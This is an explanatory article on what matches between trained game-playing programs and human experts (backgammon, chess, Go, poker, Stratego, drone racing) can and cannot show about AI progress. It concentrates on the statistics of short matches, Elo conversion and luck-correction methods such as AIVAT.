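# What contests between learned agents and human experts show about AI timelines

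## What these contests are and what they are asked to show

In contests between learned agents and human experts, a computer program that acquired its skill through training competes against people who excel at the same activity. These contests range from backgammon in the early 1990s through Go, poker, video games, simulated air combat, racing and table tennis to competitive programming. Both sides attempt the same task under the same scoring, and the result shows which did better on the day.

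People outside the games take an interest because a series of dated wins looks like a measurement of how fast AI is advancing. When DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat one of the world's strongest players 4–1 in March 2016, specialists had thought play at that level was at least ten years away, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games. Journalists often present the wins as a sequence. In *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, DeGeurin (2026) lists chess in 1997, then Go, StarCraft and Dota 2, and finally a racing drone that won outside the machines' "home turf" of simulations.

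Readers hope to get from such a sequence a capability timeline, a forecast of when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability. They usually care about general competence, which means doing well across a wide range of tasks, including tasks for which nobody prepared the system. Drawing a conclusion about general competence from a score at Go requires several separate inferences.

### How a program learns to play

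A learned agent is a program whose policy comes mainly from training on data or play, not from hand-written rules. The policy maps the agent's observations to actions or to probabilities over actions.

The usual training method is reinforcement learning. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes it as a loop in which the agent observes a situation, acts, and receives a number, the reward, for how well it did. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, normally a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less (notation from *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024). In most board games the only reward comes at the end, so the hard part is working out which earlier moves deserve the credit.

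In self-play, an agent improves by playing copies or earlier versions of itself. A toy game shows why this works. Four counters lie on a table, two players take turns removing one or two, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The agent starts with random moves and plays both sides. Over many games it finds that with two counters left, taking both always wins and taking one always loses. With four left, the results are less clear. Taking one wins 75% of the time and taking two wins 50%, because the random opponent keeps making mistakes. The agent then updates its policy and plays the updated copy. That copy never misses the win from two counters, so taking two from four now loses every time, while taking one, which leaves the opponent with three, wins every time. The agent learns that three is a losing position without being told, because its opponent improves as fast as it does.

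Self-play does not always produce a strong agent. Zhang and colleagues point out that some games contain cycles, as rock-paper-scissors does, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. In such a game, an agent can beat all its earlier versions and still lose to a style it has not played against. Tesauro worried that without dice or some other source of variety, self-play can settle into a narrow set of positions and produce a terrible strategy that holds up only against itself.

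*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as central to many superhuman results in board and video games. Superhuman here means stronger than the best human players under stated conditions, which is a lower standard than perfect play. Perfect play means choosing an optimal move in every legal position, and an agent can win many games without doing so. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) examines the gap between the two standards in Connect Four and Chomp, which are small enough that the best moves can be calculated exactly.

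### Why developers choose games

Tesauro's 1995 reasons for testing learning programs on games still hold. The rules are easy to program, the score is objective, and a computer can generate almost unlimited practice, whereas a program that learns to trade shares may have only a fixed amount of past data. The agent also doesn't have to learn how its actions change the world, because it chooses among the positions its legal moves lead to.

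Games also have recognized experts. *Learning to Play* describes dedicated Go schools in China, Korea and Japan, and professionals who live well from prize money. "Better than the best humans" therefore has a fairly definite meaning in Go, but not in managing a hospital ward or negotiating a contract. Those jobs also lack a fast simulator and an agreed score, so the features that make games convenient for research also make it risky to generalize from them.

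### TD-Gammon and Deep Blue

TD-Gammon, which Tesauro built at IBM, is the early example of a learned agent that could trouble world-class players. A neural network took in a backgammon position and estimated how the game would end, and the program chose the move that led to the best estimate. After each move, training pulled the earlier estimates toward the newest one, and after the last move toward the actual result:

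w(t+1) − w(t) = α [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1 to t

Here w stands for the network's adjustable weights, Y for its estimate, and α for the size of each correction. The gradient ∇Y(k) is the direction to change the weights to raise the estimate at step k. λ sets how far back the network corrects its earlier estimates after a surprise.

The first games, in which both sides moved at random, could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human play. After 200,000 games, a network given only the raw board played as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games. The versions that played human masters also used Neurogammon's hand-designed features, and they used a formula from the 1970s for decisions about doubling the stakes. The definition of a learned agent includes the word "mainly" to cover cases like this.

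TD-Gammon lost its test sessions against top players, but by shrinking margins. It lost by about a quarter of a point per game in 1991, a little under a fifth in 1992, and a fortieth in a later 40-game session with the former world champion Bill Robertie. The opponents changed between sessions and the samples were small. Tesauro noted that matches against masters usually run to only a few dozen games. The change in how experts played afterwards may be better evidence. For some opening rolls, nearly all of them had made the same move for 30 years. TD-Gammon played out each option thousands of times and rated a different move higher, and tournament players switched to it.

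Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, is the more famous program and the usual point of comparison, but people created or tuned by hand the large majority of the features it used to judge positions, and their weights. It lost to the world champion Garry Kasparov 4–2 in 1996 and beat him 3.5–2.5 in 1997. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), a paper by the machine's builders, reports that it averaged 126 million positions per second in its longer searches during the 1997 match and used roughly 8,000 features, such as a rook on an open file. Two automated tools helped with the evaluation. One looked for features that needed rethinking, and the other found that the weights for the pawns sheltering the king were too low. The chip's design philosophy, as presented at the Hot Chips conference, included building in every evaluation term from chess books.

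According to Deep Blue's builders, grandmasters prepared its opening book by hand, and a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games nudged it toward popular moves. The preparation aimed specifically at Kasparov never came up in the 1997 match. Their account doesn't support the claim in NPR's *A supercomputer beat a human chess champ 30 years ago* that Deep Blue had "been trained on every game Kasparov had ever played".

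Deep Blue's win showed how far fast hardware and years of expert labour could go in chess, but its chess features were no use for anything else. A win by a learned agent is also evidence about a training method that people might apply to other problems. People therefore draw larger conclusions about timelines from such wins, and those conclusions need more support.

### The main contests

In the table below, a specialist agent is trained for a single game or task, while a general-purpose model is trained on broad data and can attempt many tasks without being built for any one of them. "Simulated" covers contests that can take place entirely on a computer, including board games, cards and programming.

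The number of pilots in the 2022 drone races comes from *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023). *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the Abu Dhabi race of April 2025, which DeGeurin misdates to November. The 2026 drone results come from Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* and from *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026). The table tennis scores come from Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026) and SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros*. The scores for Generals.io, an online strategy game, come from *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The scores for poker, the commercial video games, the dogfights, the 2022 drone races and programming are the ones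 that developers or organizers published.

| Date | Contest and program | Score, program first | Human opponents | Simulated or physical | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1991 | Backgammon, TD-Gammon | −13 points in 51 games; −7 in 38; −1 in 40 | At least 8 | Simulated | Specialist |
| 1997 | Chess, Deep Blue | 3.5–2.5 | 1 | Simulated | Specialist, mostly hand-built |
| 2016, 2017 | Go, AlphaGo | 4–1; 3–0 | 2 | Simulated | Specialist |
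| 2017 | Two-player poker, Libratus | Ahead after 120,000 hands | 4 | Simulated | Specialist |
| 2018–19 | StarCraft II, AlphaStar | 10–1 | 2 | Simulated | Specialist |
| 2019 | Dota 2, OpenAI Five | 2–0 | 5 (one team) | Simulated | Specialist |
| 2020 | Air combat, AlphaDogfight winner | 5–0 | 1 | Simulated | Specialist |
| 2021 | Gran Turismo, GT Sophy | 70–86, then 104–52 in team points | 4 | Simulated | Specialist |
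| 2022 | Drone racing, Swift | 15–10 in races | 3 | Physical | Specialist |
| April 2025 | Drone racing, MonoRace | Won 2 knockout races and took the final, which neither side finished | 3 | Physical | Specialist |
| April 2025 | Table tennis, Ace | 3–2 in matches against elite players; 0–2 against professionals | 7 | Physical | Specialist |
| September 2025 | Programming, ICPC World Finals problems, OpenAI models | 12 of 12 problems; best human team 11 | 139 teams | Simulated | General-purpose |
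| December 2025 | Table tennis, Ace | 3–1 in matches | 4 | Physical | Specialist |
| January 2026 | Drone racing, TII Racing | 4–5 in races | 1 | Physical | Specialist |
| 2026 | Drone racing, Zurich agents | Ahead in 5 of 5 duels; first in 4 of 4 four-drone races | 1 | Physical | Specialist |
| 2026 | Generals.io, self-play agent | 189–67 and 32–18 | 2 strongest players | Simulated | Specialist |

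Leaving programming aside, none of these scores rests on more than a handful of people, and every program was a specialist.

### From a score to a timeline

Six steps lead from a result in that table to a forecast about AI in general.

1. From a score to playing strength: the program won, so it is the stronger player. This needs enough games, and enough different opponents, that luck or one unlucky matchup can't explain the margin.
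2. From strength to comparable skill: the program is stronger because it makes better decisions. For that, both sides must have had similar information, reaction times, equipment and rules.
3. From skill to robustness: the program would go on winning. That holds only if opponents who have had time to study it can't find a weakness they can repeat.
4. From a simulator to the physical world: the program could do the same with real equipment. The simulator has to be accurate wherever accuracy affects the result, or the training has to cover its errors.
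5. From one game to other tasks: the system, or at least the method, would do well elsewhere. The new tasks must then share what made the game learnable, or the method must be able to do without it.
6. From the date of a win to a forecast: a win this early means that general competence will come sooner. This requires that such a win be more probable if general AI is close than if it is far off, and that its date reflect more than when a well-funded team took up the game.

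A good result at one step can be followed by complete failure at the next. The agent in *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks* (2025) won about 98% of its simulated matches through defensive play that exploited the statistics of a simplified model. The paper makes no claim about real tennis.

Developers tend to make their boldest claims at the fifth step. SlashGear reports that Peter Stone, chief scientist at Sony AI, called the company's table tennis robot a breakthrough "much bigger than table tennis". He may be right, but a table tennis score isn't enough to show it. Geles and colleagues note that even within poker, going from two players to six took qualitatively different search methods.

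Doubts about the individual steps also compound. If each of the six steps has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance that all six hold is about 26% (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The 80% is only an illustration, and a step can usually hold in part. A program that people can exploit may still be very strong, and a method that carries over to only a few tasks is still useful. Some claims also don't need every step. A forecast about software can skip the fourth, and someone who only wants to know whether a drone can outfly a champion on a particular track can stop after the second.

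## How much a short match says about playing strength

The simplest way to read a match score is to treat each game as a toss of a biased coin. In this model, there are no draws, and the match winner has the same probability p of winning each game, regardless of earlier results. If p is above one half, the match winner is the stronger player. The value of p is unknown, but the score makes some values implausible.

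A short match rules out fewer possible levels of playing strength than most people expect. Three well-known results come from such matches. A program beat a human pilot 5–0 in the AlphaDogfight contest of 2020, and AlphaGo won its 2016 match 4–1. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that the top-ranked Go player Shin Jin-seo beat the program KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in July 2026.

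### Which win rates fit the score

A player who wins each game independently with probability p has a pⁿ chance of winning n games in a row. If two players are equal, so that p = 0.5, a particular side will sweep a five-game match about 3% of the time, or once in 32 matches. The smaller p is, the less likely a sweep becomes. An exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, excludes every value of p for which a result at least as extreme as the observed one would be less likely than a chosen threshold.

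A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% for error at each end. After n straight wins, the lower limit L on the win rate satisfies Lⁿ = 0.025, so L = 0.025^(1/n). For five games, the lower limit is 47.8% and the upper limit is 100%. A 5–0 sweep is therefore barely compatible with a player who would lose slightly more than half of a long series.

A one-sided interval puts the whole 5% at the lower end. The lower limit is then 0.05^(1/5), or about 55%, so the same five games show that the winner is stronger. A claim of "statistically significant" superiority after 5–0 therefore depends on which convention the analyst uses, and an honest analyst chooses it before the match. After a sixth straight win, the lower limit of the two-sided interval would also be above 50%, at 0.025^(1/6), or about 54%.

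The choice between one-sided and two-sided limits can also matter in longer series. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* reports one-sided lower limits on its agent's win rate. The limit is 79% from a 13–0 record against an older program and 51% from a 32–18 record against one of the two best humans. The 32–18 record has a one-sided p-value of 0.032, which is the chance of a result at least this extreme between equal players. Two-sided calculations for that record give a lower limit of 49%, which is below an even win rate, and a p-value of 0.065, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

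When the loser has won a game, the calculation must count the different orders in which the wins could have come. For a 4–1 result, the lower limit L solves 5L⁴(1 − L) + L⁵ = 0.025 and the upper limit U solves 1 − U⁵ = 0.025, which gives an interval from about 28% to 99.5%. For 2–1, the interval runs from about 9% to 99%, which rules out almost nothing. Shin told reporters that he couldn't say with confidence that he would consistently beat KataGo on those terms.

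### Converting a win rate into Elo points

Win rates are awkward for comparing large gaps, since 98% and 99% look alike although one player loses twice as often as the other. The Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, stretches out that end of the scale. It takes the stronger player's expected score to be 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), where D is the difference between the two ratings and a draw counts as half a win. Solving for D gives:

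D = 400 log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

A lead of 100 points implies an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points implies odds of ten to one. The table applies the formula to the three matches, with the winner's score first.

| Score | Exact 95% interval for p | Best single Elo estimate | Elo interval | Chance of this score or better between equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 48% to 100% | None | −15 to no upper limit | 3% |
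| 4–1 | 28% to 99.5% | +241 | −161 to +918 | 19% |
| 2–1 | 9% to 99% | +120 | −393 to +829 | 50% |

The 5–0 row has no single estimate because the formula gives an infinite value when p = 1. In its rating regulations, the world chess federation, FIDE (2023), calls the rating difference after a perfect score "necessarily indeterminate" and uses 800 by convention.

The far ends of these Elo intervals are not very reliable. FIDE's conversion table is based on a slightly different curve from the formula above. Both give about 240 points for a score of 80%, but for 99% the table gives 677 and the formula gives 798. A limit such as +918 therefore depends partly on the choice of curve, and five games of Go are too few to show which curve is right.

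An Elo rating also depends on who else is in the pool. In *Temporal-Difference Learning for Dragonchess*, O'Connor, Hoag and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament among five programs for a three-level chess variant. One program finished 25 Elo points above another, 1678 to 1653, although the two scored evenly against each other. The higher-rated program gained its lead against the weaker programs, drawing more games and losing far fewer than the other did.

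### Why the usual error bars fail

Most published error bars use a shortcut based on the central limit theorem, which implies that an average over many independent trials roughly follows a bell curve. For a win rate w observed over n games, the error bar is plus or minus 1.96 × √(w(1 − w)/n). After a 5–0 match, this gives 100% plus or minus zero, which wrongly implies that the winner can never lose. After 4–1, it gives a range from 45% to 115%, even though a win rate can't exceed 100%.

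In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that researchers with fewer than a few hundred data points should not use confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT). They study tests of language models, many of which now contain only tens of expensive questions, but the same arithmetic applies to games. They simulated 80,000 tests of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions with known success rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the 95% CLT intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data thousands of times, also fell short of 95%.

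The exact interval never has that fault, but it tends to be wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues prefer either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a better approximation that works well in small samples. For 4–1, the Wilson interval runs from 38% to 96%, which is narrower than the exact interval but still doesn't prove that the winner was the better player. They concede that the shortcut works when its assumptions hold, but they reply that it is hard to tell in advance how large a sample is needed, and that the alternatives are just as easy to compute.

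### What the reader believed beforehand

The method behind a 95% confidence interval captures the true value of p in at least 95% of repeated experiments. People often misread this as a 95% chance that p lies inside one particular interval. Calculating the probability that the winner is stronger requires a prior, which is how plausible each value of p was before the match. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed score.

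Let p be a player's probability of winning each game. A uniform prior treats all values of p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After five straight wins, the updated distribution, or posterior, has density 6p⁵. Its mean is 6/7, about 86%, and the probability that p exceeds one half is 1 − (1/2)⁶, about 98%. After a 4–1 win that probability is 89%, and after a 2–1 win it is 69%.

FIDE makes a similar correction when it calculates a player's first rating, adding two draws against imaginary opponents rated 1800. A newcomer who wins five games out of five is therefore treated as having scored six points out of seven, the same fraction as the Bayesian mean.

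A uniform prior is less neutral than it sounds, because it gives a 10% chance, before any games are played, that the program would win more than nine games in ten. Bowyer and colleagues defend it as a way to base the estimate on the results alone, and warn that a more informative prior can introduce bias. Someone who has watched many evenly matched contests might instead start from a prior centred on 50%, with 95% of its weight between 29% and 71% (Beta(10, 10) in standard notation). After a 5–0 result, that person's mean estimate of the winner's win rate would be 60%, with an 85% probability that the winner is the stronger player.

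Someone who expected the human to win easily could start from a Beta(2, 6) prior, which gives the program a mean win probability of 25% and only a 6% chance of being the better player. Five straight wins by the program raise that 6% to 61%, which is still far below the 98% for the reader who started with a uniform prior.

### How many games it takes

Statisticians plan a match by its power, the chance that it will detect a real difference of a given size. Suppose the organizers want 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of games they need is roughly:

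n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

If the program's true win rate is 75%, a lead of 191 Elo points, about 30 games are enough. At 60%, a lead of 70 points, the match needs about 190 games, and at 55% it needs close to 800. The formula uses a bell curve as an approximation, which is accurate enough for planning. An exact calculation supports the figure of 30. The program then has to win at least 21 games, and with a true win rate of 75% it does so 80% of the time.

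No score in a five-game match could pass this test, because even a clean sweep has a two-sided p-value of 2/32, or 6.25%.

Researchers who match programs against each other can easily play many games. O'Connor and colleagues played 1,000 games for each pair of programs, and their whole tournament of 10,000 games took about six minutes. A human champion who played ten games a day would need 19 days to play 190 games. Two of the programs split their 576 decisive games almost evenly, but the 95% interval for one program's share of wins still ran from 46.3% to 54.4%, a range of nearly 60 Elo points.

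### Obscuro's twenty games

A Fog of War chess match in August 2024 shows what a moderately longer contest can establish. In this game, each player sees only the squares that their own pieces can move to, and wins by capturing the king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes the program, Obscuro, and its games against people.

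Obscuro lists every position consistent with its observations, often up to a million, and samples at most a few hundred of them. From these it builds a tree of possible continuations, including positions that the opponent may wrongly believe are on the board. It computes an approximate equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side could improve on alone, then extends the tree where that equilibrium leads, and repeats both steps until its time for the move runs out. It then picks at random among no more than three of the best moves, which makes its play harder to predict.

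Obscuro is a borderline case of a learned agent. It evaluates individual positions with a neural network from Stockfish 14, a program for ordinary chess, and its new contribution is the search. When the developers replaced the network with a crude hand-written formula, the weakened version lost heavily to the full one but still scored 55% against the previous best program. The full version scored 85.1% against that program in 1,000 games.

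Obscuro played 20 games over two days against the top player on chess.com's Fog of War blitz leaderboard, who was rated 2318. They played at the site's most popular speed, three minutes per player plus two seconds per move. Obscuro won 16–4. The exact two-sided p-value is 0.0118, so equal players would produce a result at least this lopsided, in either direction, about once in 85 matches. The score corresponds to a lead of 241 Elo points.

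AlphaGo's 4–1 is also an 80% score and gives the same estimated lead of 241 Elo points, but Obscuro's longer match is much stronger evidence about playing strength. The exact interval for Obscuro runs from 56% to 94%, or from +44 to +486 Elo, which excludes equal strength. The three readers with different priors also agree much more closely after the longer match. The one with the uniform prior is now 99.6% sure that Obscuro is the stronger player, the one who expected a close contest is 97% sure, and the one who had backed the human is 94% sure.

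The size of the lead is less certain, since +44 would be a modest edge and +486 an overwhelming one. The developers were also somewhat lucky to get a clear answer. A program needs 15 wins in a 20-game match to pass the two-sided test. One that wins 80% of its games in the long run would pass about 80% of the time, but one that wins 60%, which is still a real advantage, would pass only 13% of the time.

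Obscuro also played 117 games against people rated between 1450 and 2006. The developers excluded 17 games because of disconnections or opponents who left early or were clearly losing on purpose, and Obscuro won 97 of the remaining 100. Even if all 17 had counted as losses, it would have won 83% of the games. The best of these opponents was rated more than 300 points below the champion, though, so the evidence from human play for Zhang and Sandholm's claim that Obscuro is superhuman is 20 games against one person.

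### Where real matches depart from the model

All these calculations assume that the games are independent, that p is constant, and that the players fixed the number of games in advance. Real matches break these assumptions in ways that usually make the evidence weaker than it looks.

Games on the same day tend to have similar results, because the human may have slept badly or settled on an opening that suits the program. If results within a group of m games have a correlation of ρ, the group carries only as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent games. Nobody has measured ρ for Obscuro's match, but a correlation of 0.1 within each day would reduce the 20 games to the equivalent of about ten and a half. An 8–2 score in ten independent games has an exact interval of 44% to 97%, which no longer rules out equal strength.

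Bowyer and colleagues tested methods for computing intervals on exam questions grouped by the passage of text they were about. Methods that ignored the grouping, including the exact interval, produced intervals that were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model that allowed success rates to differ between groups worked at every sample size. In contests with several human players, the games against each player form such a group, so a hundred games against four people are much less informative than a hundred games against a hundred people.

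The same caution applies to league tables. The Generals.io agent finished first in ten weekly standings in a row, but this is not equivalent to a 10–0 score. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* calls the standings "one longitudinal record, not ten independent tests", because each week's table carries over much of the last one.

People also change during a match. Obscuro's opponent had a night between the two sessions to analyse the first ten games. A champion who finds a weakness will lower p as the match goes on, and one who gets tired will raise it. If p drifts, the interval still describes its average over the match reasonably well, but that average may be a poor guide to the next match, which is what most readers want to know about.

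The rule for ending a match also affects how well its score measures strength. Suppose a team may play up to 20 games and can stop as soon as its program is five wins ahead. Against an exactly equal opponent, the program will reach that lead 26% of the time, but it will win the first five games only 3% of the time. A reader who sees only the final score can't tell which rule the team followed. FIDE addresses a related problem by not rating games played after one player has already won the match, unless the organizers request an exception in advance. Those games may be poor evidence of strength because the match is already decided.

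The Generals.io record has a mild form of the stopping problem. The agent's developers kept counting games against the two strongest humans after the planned two-month window, and eight of the 50 games against the player it beat 32–18 came from that extra time. Nothing suggests that they did this to improve the score, but the p-value of 0.032 for that result is valid only if nobody looked at the results before deciding when to stop.

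Selective publication does more damage than any of this, because it can't be detected from the score. If ten companies each built a program exactly as good as a human champion and each arranged a private five-game match, there would be a 27% chance that at least one program won 5–0 and an 87% chance that at least one won 4–1 or better. If the companies with worse results kept quiet, the public would see one impressive victory and have no way to correct for the other nine matches. It is hard to know how often this happens, because developers have no duty to report losses in unannounced exhibitions.

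Chess has rules that limit selective reporting of results. FIDE requires national federations to register a rated tournament before it begins, at least 30 days ahead if certain top players take part, and reports from all official FIDE tournaments must be submitted for rating. The developers of the Generals.io agent came close to this standard by playing on a public server that records every game and releasing all the replays. The agent's 22–1 record in a custom series against an earlier learned program includes a loss that the developers blamed on their own connection failure.

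## Longer matches, more opponents and less luck

Every contest samples both games and people. Playing more games against the same expert measures the agent's edge over that expert more precisely. It is much less useful for predicting how the agent would do against other experts, who may play in a different style or be better at spotting its weaknesses. If Obscuro had played its Fog of War opponent 2,000 times instead of 20, its edge over that player would be clear, but the evidence would still come from one person.

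### A hundred games against one expert

Suppose a team wants to know how its agent does on average against experts in general, and plays m games against one of them. Let r be the correlation between any two results against that person. As with games on the same day, the correlation makes the variance of the average 1 + (m − 1)r times as large, so the m games are worth only n games against n different experts:

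n = m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With r = 0.1, 100 games against one expert give about as much information as nine games against nine different experts. A thousand games are equivalent to 9.9, and the effective number can't exceed 1/r, which is ten. If the team splits its 100 games among four experts, the effective number rises to 29, and with 100 experts it reaches 100. A correlation of 0.1 isn't extreme. For an agent that wins half its games overall, it means the win rate varies between experts with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points.

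### How luck hides skill in poker

Poker adds a great deal of luck to this problem. In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players each get two private cards, share up to five public ones, and can bet up to their whole stack. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. A professional aims to win at least 50 mbb per hand, and a player who folds every hand loses 750.

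In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands against the program Claudico over seven days and won by 91 mbb per hand. Poker players consider that a huge margin, but Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) point out in *AIVAT* that the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

A year later, a group based mainly at the University of Alberta tested a stronger program, DeepStack (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017). Whenever DeepStack has to act, it works out a strategy for the next few moves, using a neural network to estimate what each possible private hand would be worth after those moves. The developers trained the network before the match on millions of randomly generated poker situations.

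In late 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack. DeepStack won an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, with a 95% margin of error of 220 mbb, or a standard error of about 112. These figures imply that the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 24 big blinds, nearly 500 times the 50 mbb edge that a good professional hopes for. A player with a true edge of that size would have to play about 870,000 hands before the margin of error shrank to 50 mbb.

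### Removing luck with AIVAT

Variance reduction is a statistical correction that reduces the effect of luck on a result, so that fewer games are needed. The standard method in poker is AIVAT ("action-informed value assessment tool"). It relies on researchers knowing exactly how likely each card was and how often their own agent's strategy would have bet or folded, although they don't know the human's strategy.

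AIVAT starts with a value function, which gives a rough estimate of how many chips the agent will win from any given point. At each random event with known probabilities, it averages the estimates over every possible outcome and subtracts the estimate for the actual outcome. It adds the difference to the result of the hand, so the correction is negative after a lucky card and positive after an unlucky one.

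Suppose an agent wins 10 chips in the following hand. The first public card was equally likely to help it (estimated value +4) or hurt it (−2). With the helpful card, its strategy was to bet 75% of the time (+5) and check 25% of the time (+1). After the opponent called, the last card was equally likely to help (+10) or hurt (−4).

| Event | Average over what could have happened | Estimate after what did happen | Correction |
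|---|---|---|---|
| First public card helps the agent | +1 | +4 | −3 |
| Agent bets | +4 | +5 | −1 |
| Opponent calls | Unknown strategy | | None |
| Last public card helps the agent | +3 | +10 | −7 |

The corrections add up to −11, so the luck-adjusted result is 10 − 11 = −1. If the last card had gone the other way, the agent would have lost 4 chips and the last correction would have been +7, which also gives −1, so the adjusted result does not depend on the last card. It is the sum of the hand's starting value, +1, and the −2 from the opponent's good call, which lowered the agent's prospects from +5 to +3.

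AIVAT also uses the fact that the opponent can't see the agent's private cards, and so would have acted the same way whatever they were. Suppose the agent is equally likely to hold a king or a queen, and bets 90% of the time with the king and 30% of the time with the queen. After a bet, there is a 75% chance that it holds the king. If the agent would win 10 chips with the king and lose 10 with the queen, AIVAT starts from 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = +5, whichever card the agent held. It averages the corrections over the possible private cards in the same way.

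Burch and colleagues prove that AIVAT is unbiased, so over many hands the adjusted average approaches the true one. Each correction averages zero over the possible outcomes, whatever value function is used. With a poor value function, AIVAT removes less luck but still doesn't favour either side.

The gain depends on how good the value function is. Burch and colleagues used a crude value function in a million simulated hands of no-limit hold'em and cut the standard deviation of a hand's result from 26 chips to 8. The number of hands a match needs grows with the square of the standard deviation, so a match would need about 90% fewer hands. DeepStack's network served as a much better value function and cut the standard deviation by 85%.

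### What the poker matches measured

With AIVAT, DeepStack's win rate against the 33 professionals was 486 mbb per hand, and the margin of error fell from 220 to 40. The changes for individual players were larger. Eleven players completed the requested 3,000 hands, and three of them finished ahead of DeepStack in chips. After the correction, DeepStack was ahead of all eleven, and its lead over ten of them was statistically significant. One player's result changed from a win of 87 mbb per hand to a loss of 411.

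Once most of the luck is gone, the number of players becomes the main limit on precision. DeepStack's adjusted win rates against the eleven finishers ranged from 70 to 1,009 mbb, with an average of 394. The margin of error on that average is about 41 if it describes only those eleven players, but it grows to about 230 if they stand for professionals in general, because the differences between players then count as well. In the formula, the correlation between two adjusted hands against the same player is less than 0.01, but that still reduces the effective sample from 3,000 hands per player to about 130.

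The eleven may not represent professionals very well either. The developers recruited self-described professionals through the International Federation of Poker and offered prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars to the top three finishers only. The 22 players who stopped early lost an average of about 740 mbb per hand, almost exactly what they would have lost by folding every time. Some may have been weak players, and others may have stopped trying once a prize was out of reach. Either way, the overall figure of 486 probably overstates DeepStack's edge over a motivated professional, and 394 is a better guide.

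Libratus, which Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown built at Carnegie Mellon University, faced stronger opposition in January 2017, when it played four specialists in the two-player game. They played from morning to evening for 20 days, for a prize pool of $200,000, and Libratus was ahead after 120,000 hands. That is nearly three times as many hands as DeepStack played, with about an eighth as many people. Four players are a reasonable sample for testing whether Libratus could beat the leading specialists of the day, because there weren't many of them. But if the same four are used to estimate how it would do against professionals in general, the 95% margin is at least 1.6 times the standard deviation between players, however many hands they play.

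Sandholm and Brown's next program, Pluribus, played 10,000 hands against five humans at a time, drawn from a pool of 13. It lost chips overall, but its developers concluded that it was superhuman because AIVAT, which corrects for luck, showed that it had played better than its opponents and had been unlucky. Their claim depends on that correction, and on nobody having adjusted it to suit the result.

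Kim and Sandholm (2026) show in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* that such an adjustment can be badly misleading. Using the published Pluribus hands, they tuned the value function after the fact to make the results look as consistent as possible. Pluribus and all 13 humans then appeared to be winning more than 2,000 mbb per hand, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. By tuning for a different target, they could produce overwhelming statistical evidence either that Pluribus had won or that it had lost.

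The proof that AIVAT is unbiased assumes a value function that doesn't depend on the hands under study, so Kim and Sandholm conclude that researchers must choose that function before they see the data. DeepStack's network met this condition. Kim and Sandholm also say that the original Pluribus results were correct. Sandholm is not a neutral judge of his own program, but the hand histories are public, so others can check the results.

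### Stratego, from third place to a clear win

Developers can also reach more opponents by entering their agent on a public ladder, a website that pairs players for rated games and ranks them. DeepMind did this with DeepNash, an agent for Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) describe the agent in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*.

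DeepNash learned entirely from self-play. In games of hidden information, self-play tends to cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. To prevent this, the developers penalized the agent for moving too far from a reference policy. Once learning had stabilized, they made the resulting policy the new reference and repeated the process.

In April 2022, DeepNash played 50 ranked matches in two weeks on Gravon, the largest online platform for Stratego, and won 42 of them. Its rating of 1799 put it third for the year, behind players rated 1868 and 1831. It was also third on the all-time list, which covers ranked games since 2002. Third place supports Perolat and colleagues' claim that DeepNash reached human expert level, but not a stronger claim.

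The stronger result came from Ataraxos, a program built by a team at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and New York University. It also learns from self-play, with large changes to its policy early in training and small ones later. A second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and before each move the program plays out its options against many such predictions. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that training cost a few thousand dollars and that its main part used about 1/500 as much computing as DeepNash's.

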